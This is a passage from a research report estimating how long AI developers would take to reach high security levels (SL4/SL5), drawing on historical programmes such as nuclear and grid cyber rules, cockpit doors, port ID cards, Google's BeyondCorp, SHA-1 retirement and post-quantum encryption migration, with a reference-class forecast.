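The Palo Verde nuclear plant in Arizona had trouble completing the last stage of its plan. The regulator, the NRC, approved the plan in July 2011, 28 months after issuing the rule, and later gave the plant until 30 September 2017 to finish. The plant installed a new security system in January 2017, but staff hadn't finished documenting its configuration, which delayed the cyber security assessment. They also had to modify a weather-data system and change 30 procedures. The NRC extended the deadline by three months in *Palo Verde Nuclear Generating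 Station, Units 1, 2, and 3* (2017).

Nuclear plants that were closing got much longer to meet the cybersecurity requirements. Vermont Yankee got until July 2019 (Faher 2017), and Oyster Creek in New Jersey got until August 2021. An NRC spokesman said Oyster Creek already had most of the upgrades because it had met the first seven milestones, according to 105.7 The Hawk's *Oyster Creek NPP given extension to complete cybersecurity requirements*. These extensions seem reasonable, since a reactor that has shut down permanently is much less dangerous.

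In June 2014 the industry's trade group, the Nuclear Energy Institute, asked the NRC to limit the rule to devices that could directly cause core damage, spent-fuel sabotage or an emergency shutdown. It argued that plants were spending time and money on fax machines and pagers. The NRC answered seven years later, a month after inspectors had finished checking the plants. In *Protection of Digital Computer and Communication Systems and Networks* (2021), it replied that an attacker could also cause harm indirectly, and that plants could already exclude irrelevant devices after analysing them. In the meantime, the plants had to do work that the NRC might have decided was unnecessary.

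Those checks had begun in 2017. A team of two inspectors and two contractors spent two weeks at each site, and by the end of March 2019 the inspections had covered only 24 of 57 licensees (NRC Office of the Inspector General, *Audit of NRC's Cyber Security Inspections at Nuclear Power Plants*, 2019). The last inspections finished in July 2021, more than three and a half years after the plants' main deadline (NRC Office of the Inspector General, *Status of Recommendations*, 2021).

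Inspectors looked at samples, so they didn't confirm that every control worked on every device. The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Cybersecurity Inspection Program* (2026) reports that two more rounds of inspections since 2022 have found hundreds of deficiencies across the country's plants. The audit still describes the inspection programme as fundamentally robust. But the NRC has now cut inspections from every two years to every three, and a third of its 24 qualified inspectors have less than a year's experience.

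### The power grid

In August 2003 a blackout cut power to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. Overgrown trees and faulty software were among the causes. It wasn't an attack, but it persuaded Congress that voluntary reliability rules weren't enough. Also in 2003, the industry's standards body, now called the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), adopted a voluntary cyber security standard. In 2005 Congress gave the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) the power to approve mandatory standards, which NERC would write.

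NERC submitted eight Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) cyber security standards to FERC in August 2006, and FERC approved them in January 2008. ERCOT's *Cyber Standards Final Rule FERC Order 706* (2008) counts 72 weeks of deliberation, public comment and rule writing before the approval. Power companies then had until 2009 or 2010, depending on the company and the requirement, to be ready for an audit.

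FERC's *Mandatory Reliability Standards for Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2008) approved the standards but also ordered NERC to rewrite parts of them. The first version told companies to apply the rules using "reasonable business judgment", which FERC feared would let them put their own interests ahead of the grid. It also let companies accept a risk instead of meeting a requirement. FERC wanted both provisions removed.

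Power companies warned that the revisions would slow them down. The Edison Electric Institute, a trade group, argued that its members would have an incentive to stop work until they knew what the new version required. FERC replied that the revisions were too important to put off until 2009 or 2010. It kept the original deadlines and said auditors should not enforce the changes until the first phase was over. This gave companies a reason to finish version 1, but they knew they would have to redo some of the work.

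| Version | Approved | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | January 2008 | Phased in by 2010 |
| 2 | September 2009 | FERC approved its replacement six months later |
| 3 | March 2010 | Stayed in force until version 5 |
| 4 | April 2012 | Never took effect |
| 5 | November 2013 | In force from 2016 |

Under the later versions, companies had to work out again which equipment the rules covered, and then got a new period in which to comply. At first, companies identified their critical equipment through their own risk assessments. Version 4 replaced these with 17 fixed criteria. Before version 4 took effect, FERC let companies go straight to version 5, which sorted all relevant systems into high, medium and low impact.

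Some of the preparation for version 4 remained useful, because version 5's medium category covered many similar power stations and transmission facilities. The grid kept its version 3 protections in the meantime. But the improvements FERC had ordered in January 2008 took about eight years to reach the most important control centres and power stations.

Even then, the rules had gaps, which FERC's *Version 5 Critical Infrastructure Protection Reliability Standards* (2013) told NERC to fix:

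- Low-impact systems had to have some protection, but the standard didn't specify any controls for them. They also had 36 months to comply, while the others had 24, according to National Law Review.
- Laptops and USB sticks fell outside the main definition if workers connected them for 30 days or less.
- The standards did not adequately protect the communication networks that link the equipment.

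The first gap is understandable, because losing one small substation rarely endangers the whole grid. But an attacker who got into many small sites at once might do much more damage. Another gap arose because the first CIP standards exempted nuclear plants, although the NRC did not regulate all the equipment there. FERC's *Mandatory Reliability Standards for Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2009) closed this gap.

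Regional bodies monitor the companies for NERC, and no one seems to have confirmed that the whole grid complied with version 5.

### Reinforced cockpit doors

Airlines and regulators moved much faster after hijackers seized four airliners on 11 September 2001. Within weeks, US airlines were fitting bars and stronger locks to existing cockpit doors under temporarily relaxed rules on modifying aircraft. Congress ordered stronger doors in November. In January 2002 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) published a standard for doors that could withstand forced entry, gunfire and shrapnel, with a deadline of 9 April 2003. US airlines met the deadline across several thousand aircraft.

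The FAA set the same deadline for foreign airlines flying to the United States. The United Nations' aviation agency required similar doors on larger passenger aircraft worldwide from November 2003. The retrofit therefore took about a year and a half for flights to and within the United States and a little over two years under the worldwide rule.

The job was quick mainly because each aircraft needed one fairly simple part, so nobody had to work out which of many devices the rule covered. Engineers did have to solve some problems, such as letting air pass through the doorway quickly if the cabin suddenly lost pressure, because the pressure difference could otherwise damage the aircraft. But once the FAA had approved a design for one type of aircraft, airlines could install the same door on hundreds of them.

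The FAA also had strong power to enforce its deadline, because an airliner without an approved door could no longer carry passengers. The government paid part of the cost, so the airlines had less reason to resist.

Urgency probably mattered as much as the simplicity of the part. In 2018 Congress told the FAA to require a second barrier to protect the cockpit when a pilot opens the door during a flight. The FAA issued the rule in June 2023, and it applies only to newly built aircraft. The barrier is also a simple part, and the regulator was the same, but the rule took more than four and a half years instead of four months.

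The stronger cockpit doors also made one kind of insider attack easier. In 2015 a Germanwings co-pilot locked the captain out and crashed the aircraft, killing all 150 people on board.

### The port workers' card

The Maritime Transportation Security Act of November 2002 required a biometric identity card for people who enter secure areas of ports and ships without an escort. The card is called the Transportation Worker Identification Credential (TWIC). According to GAO, the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) planned to issue the first cards in August 2004, to about six million workers.

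TSA missed that date by three years. MarineLink, summarising GAO's findings, gave three main reasons: officials struggled to get timely approval for a prototype test, needed extra time to decide what cost-benefit data to collect, and had to do more work to assess card technologies. The project hadn't yet begun installing anything at the ports.

In August 2006 TSA split the programme into one rule for the cards and another for the machines that read them. It issued the card rule in January 2007 and the first cards that October. Ports nationwide had to require the card by April 2009, and more than two million people held one in August 2025. But where a port has no reader, a guard usually inspects the card by eye and doesn't use the fingerprint data. Federal agencies had the same problem when staff logged in without using their smart cards.

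GAO (2007) reported that TSA planned to propose the card-reader rule in 2008. The Coast Guard, which regulates port security, didn't issue a final rule until August 2016. In August 2018, three weeks before the rule was due to take effect, Congress blocked it until lawmakers received an assessment of whether the card programme worked. Congress had ordered the card nearly 16 years earlier.

The Coast Guard then postponed the date to May 2023 for some facilities, and Congress postponed it again to May 2026 at the earliest. In October 2024 the Coast Guard chose 8 May 2029 (Coast Guard, *TWIC*, 2024). The latest delay doesn't apply to facilities that receive ships certified to carry more than 1,000 passengers. If the new date holds, the last facilities will have to use card readers more than 26 years after the original law.

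### Rule-making time and engineering time

The table below counts the time from the event, law or formal proposal that started the rule-making to the final rule as rule-making, and the time from the final rule to the deadline as work.

| Programme | Writing the rule | Doing the work | Share: rule / work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear plants | 29 months, from October 2006 | 105 months, to December 2017 | 22% / 78% |
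| Power grid, version 5 | 70 months, from January 2008 | About 30 months, to 2016 | 70% / 30% |
| Cockpit doors | 4 months, from September 2001 | 15 months, to April 2003 | 21% / 79% |
| Port cards | 50 months, from November 2002 | 27 months, to April 2009 | 65% / 35% |
| Port card readers | 165 months, from November 2002 | 153 months, to May 2029 | 52% / 48% |

Some of these shares depend heavily on what counts as rule-making and what counts as work. The nuclear plants' 105 months of work include the time they spent writing plans and waiting for approval, which took 28 months at Palo Verde. Counting those 28 months as rule-making would change the split to 43 percent for the rules and 57 percent for the work.

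Most of the time counted as work on the card readers at ports was postponement. The 2016 rule originally gave facilities two years to comply, which is probably a better estimate of how long installation takes. By that measure, making the rule took about 87 percent of the time from the law to the planned finish. Grid companies were also carrying out earlier versions of the security standards while NERC and FERC worked on version 5.

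More engineers would therefore have done little to speed up adoption of the port readers, and could have shortened only the last two and a half years of the wait for version 5. Nuclear plants would have saved 29 months if the rule had been issued instantly, but they would still have needed several years to assess and protect all their devices.

An AI developer can avoid much of the rule-making delay because it doesn't need a regulator's permission to start on SL5. But it needs to know what to build, and the 2026 draft standard leaves some expensive design choices unsettled, such as whether an enclave needs its own building. A developer that waited for the final version before ordering anything would create the same pause that the power companies warned about.

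## How long did large technology changes such as new encryption take?

Google and Microsoft each took years to change how their staff and systems log in, although they had plenty of money and controlled most of the technology. Changes that depended on the whole internet took longer. Browsers stopped accepting the hash function SHA-1 twelve years after cryptographers showed how to attack it, and US agencies have until the end of 2030 to stop using it. On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI announced that they would replace their vulnerable encryption by mid-2027, years earlier than planned. They can attempt this because cryptographers and software makers have spent ten years preparing the replacement.

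| Programme | Threat recognised | Measure decided | First deployed | Full coverage verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's internal access (BeyondCorp) | December 2009 | About 2011 | By 2014 | No published date; most staff by 2017 |
| Google's security keys | December 2009 | By early 2013 | By 2014 | Required for all staff from early 2017 |
| Microsoft's Secure Future Initiative | June 2023 | November 2023 | 2024 | Not by November 2025 |
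| Browsers' refusal of SHA-1 | February 2005 | November 2013 | January 2017 | May 2017, on public websites |
| Quantum-resistant encryption, US government | August 2015 | May 2022 | No firm date | Due 2030 to 2035 |
| Quantum-resistant encryption, Anthropic and OpenAI | 2026, exact date withheld | By December 2026 | Not published | Switch due by mid-2027 |

### Google after Operation Aurora

In December 2009 Google discovered that hackers in China had broken into its corporate network and stolen intellectual property. The campaign, known as Operation Aurora, also hit at least 20 other companies. At the time, Google still trusted a computer more if it was on the office network.

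Google began a programme called BeyondCorp in about 2011 to remove that trust. It was an early version of the zero trust approach that the Pentagon adopted a decade later. The work had to happen in roughly this order:

1. Engineers built one inventory of all company computers from more than 15 separate sources and gave each computer a certificate to prove its identity.
2. They linked the login system to personnel records, so that access changed when somebody changed jobs or left.
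3. They put a gateway in front of internal applications. It checked the person, the computer and the computer's condition at every request.
4. They set up an office network with no special privileges, so that a laptop at a desk had to pass the same checks as one in a café.
5. They moved staff to that network in groups and withdrew the old remote-access connections.

The last step could have stopped people from working, so Google tested it first. Software on employees' computers recorded which traffic the new network would have blocked, and Google moved people over after a month in which almost all their traffic would have been allowed. Applications that didn't run in a browser needed special handling. Errors in the inventory also mattered much more than before, because a wrong entry could lock someone out.

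Most Google staff were using BeyondCorp by 2017, about six years after the programme began. Google doesn't seem to have published a date by which every application had moved to it. The company grew from about 20,000 employees to about 80,000 between the intrusion and 2017, so the network kept growing while engineers were converting it.

Google's switch to security keys was simpler. A security key is a small device that signs a login request for one particular web address, so a fake site can't reuse the signature. Google helped develop the technology and published its plans in early 2013. It then added support for the keys to its browser and login system, handed them out, and let staff use them alongside one-time codes. In early 2017 it made the keys compulsory. By July 2018 Google said that none of its more than 85,000 employees had lost a work account to phishing since the keys became compulsory.

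Google's switch to security keys took about four years. Federal agencies had made far less progress after almost eleven years with smart cards, which do much the same job. Google had the advantage of controlling the browser, the login system and the staff's equipment. The keys were also easier to use than what they replaced. In a two-year study covering more than 50,000 employees, Google found that the keys cut login time by nearly two-thirds, and that one-time codes failed about 3 percent of the time while the keys never did. Most of the controls for SL5 would slow researchers' work, so staff would have less reason to welcome them.

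The keys also protect against only one route of attack. In June 2025 a criminal group got into a Google customer database hosted by Salesforce. The group was known for phoning employees and persuading them to approve a malicious application, which a key does not prevent.

### Microsoft's Secure Future Initiative

In June 2023 the US State Department noticed strange activity in its email and alerted Microsoft. Chinese hackers had obtained a Microsoft signing key and used it to forge the tokens that prove a user has logged in. They read mail at 22 organisations, including the US commerce secretary's. Microsoft never established how they got the key. It dated from 2016 and should have been out of use by 2021, but Microsoft had stopped replacing such keys by hand after an outage and hadn't yet automated the job. The key was also meant only for consumer accounts, but Microsoft's business mail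 wrongly accepted it. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel, concluded in 2024 that the intrusion was preventable.

Microsoft announced the Secure Future Initiative in November 2023. Two months later it found that Russian spies had read its executives' email after getting in through an old test account without two-factor login. In May 2024 it expanded the programme, told staff to put security ahead of new features, and tied part of senior executives' pay to security goals.

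| Measure | September 2024 | April 2025 | November 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Login tokens for Microsoft's own applications checked by one standard piece of software | 73% | 90% | 94% |
| Staff using login methods that resist phishing | Not comparable | 92% | 99.6% |

According to Microsoft's own progress reports, use of the standard software rose by 17 percentage points in the first seven months but by only about four in the next seven. The remaining systems were probably the oldest or the hardest to convert. They matter a great deal because the 2023 hackers got in through a mail system that checked tokens incorrectly.

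By April 2025 Microsoft had put the equivalent of 34,000 engineers working full-time for 11 months into the programme, or about 31,000 years of work. That is more than 800 times the upper estimate for Anthropic's hardening effort of spring 2026. Microsoft has far more old software to fix, so the comparison is weak evidence about efficiency, but it does show that a rich company can assign tens of thousands of engineers and still be unfinished. In April 2025, 17 months after the start, Microsoft counted five of the programme's 28 objectives as nearly complete.

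Good percentages can also omit a risk that nobody measured. In July 2025 ProPublica reported that Microsoft was using engineers in China to help maintain the Pentagon's cloud systems. American escorts supervised the engineers but often lacked the skill to judge their work. Microsoft ended the practice within days, which suggests that the obstacle to ending it had not been technical.

### Retiring SHA-1

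A hash function turns a file of any size into a short fingerprint. Two files with the same fingerprint are called a collision. Digital signatures normally cover only the fingerprint, so anyone who can create a collision can move a valid signature from a harmless file to a malicious one. The hash function SHA-1 produces 160-bit fingerprints, and finding a collision by brute force should take about 2^80 attempts. In February 2005, Xiaoyun Wang, Yiqun Lisa Yin and Hongbo Yu announced a method that needed about 2^69 attempts, 2,048 times fewer.

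The attack on SHA-1 was still too expensive for almost anyone to carry out, but attacks usually improve. A safer family of hash functions, SHA-2, already existed. In 2006 NIST told federal agencies to stop using SHA-1 for signatures by the end of 2010. It later extended the deadline to the end of 2013.

Websites were slow to switch because the first to do so would have lost visitors whose old computers and phones couldn't read the new certificates, the files that prove a site's identity. A site also gained little by switching while browsers still trusted SHA-1 certificates from everyone else. Pressure from browser makers ended the delay. In November 2013 Microsoft announced that Windows would reject SHA-1 certificates from 2017, and in September 2014 Google said that Chrome would start showing warnings.

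In October 2015, researchers estimated that a SHA-1 collision would cost $75,000 to $120,000 in rented computing. Certificate companies had been considering a proposal to keep issuing SHA-1 certificates for another year, but its sponsor then withdrew it. Microsoft and Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, considered bringing the cut-off forward to mid-2016, but neither did. In January 2016, Firefox began rejecting newly issued SHA-1 certificates. Some users lost access to secure websites because security products on their networks were still creating such certificates, and Mozilla had to reverse the change temporarily. The payment processor Worldpay then needed an exception because thousands of its card terminals couldn't handle the replacement.

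Chrome and Firefox stopped accepting SHA-1 on public websites in early 2017, and Microsoft's browsers followed in May. Google and the Dutch research institute CWI produced the first actual SHA-1 collision in February 2017. The browsers finished 42 months after Microsoft's announcement and more than 12 years after the attack. Most of the delay came before anyone with power over the whole system had committed to a date.

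This is also one of the few cases with convincing evidence of how widely the change was made. Once a browser rejects SHA-1, any public site that still uses it stops working, so nobody has to rely on the owner's report. Browsers didn't apply this rule to private company networks, and SHA-1 survived in many other products. In December 2022, NIST gave the government until 31 December 2030 to remove the rest, almost 26 years after the attack.

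### Preparing encryption for quantum computers

Most secure connections rely on mathematical problems that ordinary computers can't solve in a useful time. In 1994 Peter Shor showed that a large quantum computer could solve them. Nobody has built one big enough, but a spy can record encrypted traffic now and read it later if one is built. In August 2015 the NSA said it would move to new algorithms, called post-quantum algorithms, and in December 2016 NIST asked cryptographers to propose some.

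NIST published its first three standards in August 2024, almost eight years after the call. Much of that time went into letting people attack the candidates. One of them, SIKE, survived several rounds before researchers broke it in 2022 with an ordinary computer in about an hour. A faster process might have made it a standard. The testing continues. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported in July that its model had significantly weakened HAWK, a newer signature scheme that no production system depended on. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted in Willison (2026), thought there was no better time for AI to become good at codebreaking, because the world was still choosing its new algorithms.

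Some companies adopted new encryption before the standards were final. NIST picked an algorithm called Kyber in July 2022, and The Hacker News reported that Zoom was offering it for video meetings by May 2024. The US government set a slower schedule in May 2022, with a goal of removing as much of the quantum risk as feasible by 2035.

In June 2026, the White House's *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (2026) brought the deadline forward, by nearly five years according to SecureWorld's *2030 Clock Is Ticking*. It ordered new rules requiring the most important civilian federal systems to use post-quantum key establishment (how two computers agree on a secret key) by the end of 2030 and post-quantum digital signatures by the end of 2031. Federal contractors would also have to comply by the end of 2030, under a rule that officials had yet to propose. In October, the NSA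 (2026) restated the rules for systems that handle military and classified information. New commercial systems must support post-quantum algorithms from 2027, and by 2030 agencies must phase out old ones that can't.

### The findings of late 2026

On 2 December 2026 the NSA (2026) told the owners of those systems to speed up immediately. AI companies had privately reported weaknesses in some cryptography now in use. According to Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, the NSA and two other US agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat", but the NSA told operators in its guidance to remove several encryption methods, including some that websites commonly use. Eight large technology companies backed the faster move the same day in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026) but gave no date of their own.

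Three days later Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI confirmed that they had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. They didn't name the algorithms, but said the flaws lie in the underlying mathematics and don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards. Both companies said they were bringing forward their own migration "from several years out to the first half of 2027", with critical systems finishing earlier.

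Outsiders can't check the findings themselves because the companies have withheld their methods. In *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), written about the July discoveries, Green explained that anyone can verify a complete attack that runs in a few hours, because its inventors can share the code. The best confirmation comes from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. In *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*, Martin (2026) reported that its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, said "that discovery is new, and that discovery is valid". Whitehouse saw no immediate threat and expected any use of the weaknesses to remain limited to states.

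The cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, guessed from the wording of the NSA's advice that the most common elliptic curves, which secure a large share of internet connections, are probably broken or much weaker than people thought. He advised changing key exchange first, because spies are already recording traffic. He now considered changing signatures urgent too, though it had seemed able to wait because a forger gains nothing until an attack works.

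For AI developers, forged signatures may be a bigger threat than decrypted recordings of past traffic. Stored files such as weights are normally protected by a different kind of encryption, such as AES, which quantum computers threaten much less. But a thief who could forge signatures might pass as an authorised administrator, or load malicious software onto the machines that hold the weights.

### How far the deadline moved

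| Who | Announced | Deadline | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| US government, overall goal | May 2022 | 2035 | More than 13 years |
| US government, most important civilian systems | June 2026 | End of 2030 for keys, end of 2031 for signatures | 4.5 and 5.5 years |
| British agency, highest-priority systems | Unchanged in December 2026 | End of 2030 | About 4 years from the warning |
| Anthropic and OpenAI, own systems | December 2026 | First half of 2027 | Under 7 months |

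If "several years" meant three, the two companies cut their remaining time by about 80 percent. They know exactly what they found, which probably explains much of why they reacted differently from everyone else. Seven months may also be an underestimate of the work, because the companies haven't said when they made the discoveries and could have started migrating well before they announced it.

The government bodies were more cautious about dates. Britain's NCSC called for urgent action within its existing timetable, and Whitehouse said only that the deadlines "aren't optional". NIST (2026) asked organisations to "aggressively accelerate" their plans, starting with high-risk systems, but set no new deadline. These agencies advise thousands of organisations with old equipment and small budgets, and a date that most of them would miss might not help. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic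 on X*, warned that panic is an expensive way to carry out large upgrades. It is especially expensive when the people doing them don't know which algorithms to replace first.

A seven-month switch is plausible for software because the standards are finished and common programs already support them. Whitehouse estimated that post-quantum encryption protects about 70 percent of British internet traffic, mostly through automatic updates. An AI company can update its own programs and require its suppliers to support the new algorithms. In this respect the switch resembles the federal smart-card sprint of 2015.

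Hardware will be harder to update because many devices check the signature on their built-in software with an algorithm that the manufacturer fixed at the factory. The NSA warned that such algorithms may be difficult or impossible to update and that some owners will have to replace the equipment. The draft SL5 standard depends on chips that run only signed code, so a chip with a weak signature check could fail the standard even if the developer quickly updated everything else.

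Certification could also delay the migration. Federal agencies need NIST-validated cryptographic products, and CyberScoop quoted a NIST official who said the validation queue would be in much better shape if the agency hadn't lost staff. The June order required NIST to speed up validation within 180 days. It also required NIST to try the migration on some of its own systems by the end of 2027, six months after Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish migrating all of theirs.

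This is unlikely to be the last such change. On 30 November Anthropic had published a theoretical quantum attack on lattice problems, which underlie the main new standards. *Anthropic research does not threaten post-quantum cryptography, says NCSC* (Woollacott, 2026) reports the British agency's view that the attack did not threaten those standards. A stronger attack would have broken the standards everyone was hurrying to adopt. NIST's *Considerations for Achieving Crypto Agility* (2025) recommends building systems whose algorithms their owners can replace without stopping work. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, called this ability the real measure of readiness.

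By 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI had announced the switch but not completed it. They hadn't said whether "our own systems" includes the cloud companies' machines that run much of their work, how they would treat hardware that can't be updated, or who would check the result.

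## What do the past cases predict for AI developers?

The past cases suggest that an AI developer would need about five years to reach SL4 and six and a half to reach SL5, counting from a funded decision to verified full coverage. The ranges are wide, at three and a half to ten years for SL4 and four and a half to twelve for SL5. These estimates are based on thirteen security programmes, most of which have no date for verified full coverage, and on adjustments that are partly guesswork.

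### Thirteen programmes side by side

The table gives lags from the decision in years, rounded to the nearest half year. A plus sign marks a programme that had not verifiably finished when last measured, so its figure is a minimum. Where only the year of an event is known, the lag is calculated as if it happened mid-year. The table leaves out the switch to new encryption that Anthropic and OpenAI announced only this month.

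| Programme | First deployment | Verified coverage | Slip against first deadline | Organisations | New hardware or buildings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locks on nuclear weapons in NATO | Unclear | 2+ | No known deadline | One government | Locks |
| Federal smart cards | 2 | 10.5+ | 6.5+ | Dozens of agencies | Cards and readers |
| Defence contractors' security standard | No reliable date | 11+ | 8.5+ | About 200,000 | Some equipment |
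| Zero trust in the Pentagon | 1.5 | 4+ | Not yet due | One department with 58 components | Mostly software |
| Cyber security at nuclear plants | 4 | 12.5 | 3.5, for inspections | About 60 plants | Some equipment |
| Cyber security on the power grid | 2 | 8+ | Unknown | Hundreds of companies | Some equipment |
| Cockpit doors | 0.5 | 1.5 | None | Dozens of airlines | Doors |
| Port workers' card and readers | 5 | 24+ | 3, for the first cards | Many port and ship operators | Cards and readers |
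| Google's BeyondCorp | 3 | 6+ | No public deadline | One | Mostly software |
| Google's security keys | 1.5 | 4 | No public deadline | One | Small devices |
| Microsoft's Secure Future Initiative | 0.5 | 2+ | No public deadline | One | Mostly software |
| Browsers' refusal of SHA-1 | 3 | 3.5 | 4 months | A few browser makers, all public websites | Some old devices |
| Quantum-resistant encryption, US government | No firm date | 4.5+ | Not yet due | Dozens of agencies | Some old devices |

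Some entries depend on a choice of dates. The President and the Bomb's *Document Library* lists a letter of July 1964 about changes to how the nuclear locks were being installed, so that work probably lasted at least two years. For the nuclear plants, NRC's *Power Reactor Security Requirements* (2009) set a general compliance date of March 2010, but the plants' cyber programmes followed their own schedules, so the table measures their delay from the main deadline at the end of 2017. The inspections also ran late. In *A 7-step checklist for nuclear cybersecurity readiness*, Booz Allen expected them to extend into 2020, but they ended in July 2021.

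The ten programmes with a usable date for first deployment took a median of two years to reach it, with a range of half a year to five years. Verified coverage took from a year and a half to more than 24 years. Counting each unfinished programme at its minimum possible time gives a median of four and a half years, so the true median is at least that. The Kaplan–Meier method, which medical researchers use when some patients are still alive at the end of a trial, gives an estimate of twelve and a half years. But only two of the programmes have a record that long, so one more case could change that estimate a lot.

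Of the six programmes with a known result against their first deadline, only the cockpit doors met it in full.

A hand-picked sample of thirteen cases can't support a precise probability, such as a 30 percent chance of finishing within four years. The table includes only cases that someone documented, often an auditor criticising them, so quiet successes may be missing. Many of the cases also involve the same organisations. Google appears twice, and the US government ran or regulated nine of the thirteen.

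A more important gap in the sample for SL5 is that none of these programmes had to put up a shielded building or wait for a new kind of processor, which are probably the slowest parts of the work.

### The planning fallacy and how to correct for it

People usually plan a project by listing its tasks and estimating the time for each. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky found that this "inside view" makes people underestimate how long their own projects will take, even when they know that similar ones ran late. They called this tendency the planning fallacy. *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (2013) retells Kahneman's story of a team that expected to write a school curriculum in about two years. Kahneman asked the team's curriculum expert, who had given a similar estimate, how long other teams had taken. The expert recalled that about 40 percent had never finished and the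 rest had needed seven to ten years. The team carried on anyway and finished after eight years.

In reference-class forecasting, the forecaster chooses a group of similar past projects, works out how their results were spread, and places the new project within that spread. *Reference Class Forecasting for Hong Kong's Major Roadworks Projects* (2017) explains that the method assumes the new project will do no better or worse than the old ones, and that any adjustments come afterwards.

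Bent Flyvbjerg, an Oxford researcher who studies why large projects go wrong, collected much of the evidence on IT projects. *Overspend?* (Budzier and Flyvbjerg, 2012) examined 1,355 public-sector IT projects that lasted 35 months on average. The typical project kept to its budget but took 24 percent longer than planned. Among the 18 percent that overspent by more than a quarter, the typical project took 41 percent longer than planned.

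*The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues, 2022), a larger study with cost data on 4,677 projects, found the same mixture of ordinary projects and disasters. The median project cost what its planners expected, but the average was 1.8 times the estimate because a few projects cost many times more. Delays in 962 of the projects followed a similar pattern. The study's fitted curve implies that, among projects more than 8 percent late, about one in four took over twice as long as planned and about one in ten took over three times as long.

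The researchers think this happens because the parts of an IT system depend on one another. In a simulation of 300 components, they made one component overrun at random and passed the overrun on to everything that depended on it. The simulated projects had the same rare, extreme overruns as the real ones. This shows only that the explanation could work, since the researchers assumed that each overrun passed on at full size. But the explanation fits SL5 well, because a late chip would also delay the building's design and the final tests.

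The real figures may be worse than the published ones. Only 29 of the 367 firms the researchers approached shared their data, and firms that track their projects carefully probably run them better. The sample also leaves out abandoned projects.

Other researchers dispute the psychological explanation. Forster (2018), in *Academics clash over causes of transport project cost rises*, reported that Peter Love and Dominic Ahiaga-Dagbui had found "no evidence at all" that delusion and deception were the main causes of underestimated transport costs. Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *Reference class forecasting*, reviewed 61 studies and considered the question unsettled. Some researchers blame complexity and uncertainty, and some estimators are too pessimistic. Flyvbjerg's own IT data are also evidence against the simplest version of the planning fallacy, since projects came in under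 budget about as often as over it.

A forecast from past durations doesn't need to settle this, because it uses only how long the work took, not why. A more serious criticism is the choice of cases. Cantarelli and colleagues found that reference-class forecasts were usually more accurate than conventional ones, but mostly in construction and engineering, and only when the past projects were similar enough. The thirteen programmes here are too few for a reliable forecast and also unlike one another, so narrowing the class to similar ones would leave even fewer.

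### What the fast programmes had in common

Three programmes verifiably reached full coverage within about four years: the cockpit doors, Google's security keys and the browsers' refusal of SHA-1. Eight others took longer or are still running after a longer time. Microsoft's programme is too recent to classify, and the dates for the NATO locks are too uncertain.

| Feature | Fast programmes (3) | Slow programmes (8) |
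|---|---|---|
| Serious attack in the two years before the decision | 1 | 3 |
| Suitable products already on sale | 1 | 3 |
| One organisation made the decision and did the work | 1 | 2 |
| Fewer than 100 sites | 0 | 1 |
| Anyone who did not comply was cut off | 3 | 1 |

A recent attack made surprisingly little difference to how quickly programmes finished. The cockpit doors followed an attack, but so did slower programmes such as BeyondCorp, the port workers' card and the Pentagon's zero trust programme. An attack can speed up work that is nearly ready, as it did with the smart cards in 2015, but people still have to develop any missing technology and decide what the rules should be.

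Even though defence contractors could buy nearly everything they needed in 2015, many didn't comply. There were few nuclear plants to secure, but the work was still slow because each had too many devices to assess. Airlines quickly fitted standard doors to a much larger number of aircraft.

The fast and slow programmes differ most clearly in the penalty for not complying. In the fast ones, an airliner without an approved door couldn't carry passengers, a Google employee without a key couldn't log in, and a website that still used SHA-1 stopped working in the main browsers. Regulators can also punish nuclear plants and power companies, but only after somebody finds the violation. BeyondCorp is the exception among the slow programmes because Google did withdraw the old connections, though it spent years preparing first.

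The fast programmes also each replaced one thing with a standard substitute, whereas a developer aiming for SL4 or SL5 has to change dozens of things at once. This comparison is only a hint, because there are just three fast cases and anyone sorting the cases already knows the outcomes. AI developers have few sites and can decide for themselves, but they face no automatic cut-off, so the comparison isn't encouraging for them.

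### A worked forecast

The forecast starts with the thirteen figures for verified coverage, treating each minimum as the actual time taken. The median is 4.5 years, and the middle half of the sample runs from 3.5 years (the fourth-shortest) to 10.5 years (the tenth). Each adjustment then adds or subtracts time, in years.

| Step | Short | Middle | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting figures | 3.5 | 4.5 | 10.5 |
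| Rich firms with central control | 0 | −0.5 | −3.5 |
| New data centres under construction | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Weights in constant use, infrastructure changing fast | +0.5 | +0.5 | +1 |
| Competition and no binding rule | 0 | +0.5 | +1.5 |
| Unfinished technology, SL4 | 0 | +0.5 | +1 |
| **Total for SL4** | **3.5** | **5** | **10** |
| Unfinished technology, SL5 (replaces the SL4 step) | +1 | +2 | +3 |
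| **Total for SL5** | **4.5** | **6.5** | **12** |

**Central control.** The longest programmes waited for regulators or thousands of organisations that nobody could order to act. A handful of rich AI companies can avoid most of that delay. Rule-making took 22 percent of the time at nuclear plants and 70 percent for version 5 of the grid's standards, so it seems reasonable to cut the long figure by a third. The short figure stays the same because it comes from the browser makers, who already had money and control.

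AI companies are building many data centres, and builders can install protections before the machines go into use. This saves only half a year because construction has often begun without the shielding that SL5 needs, and adding it later is slow.

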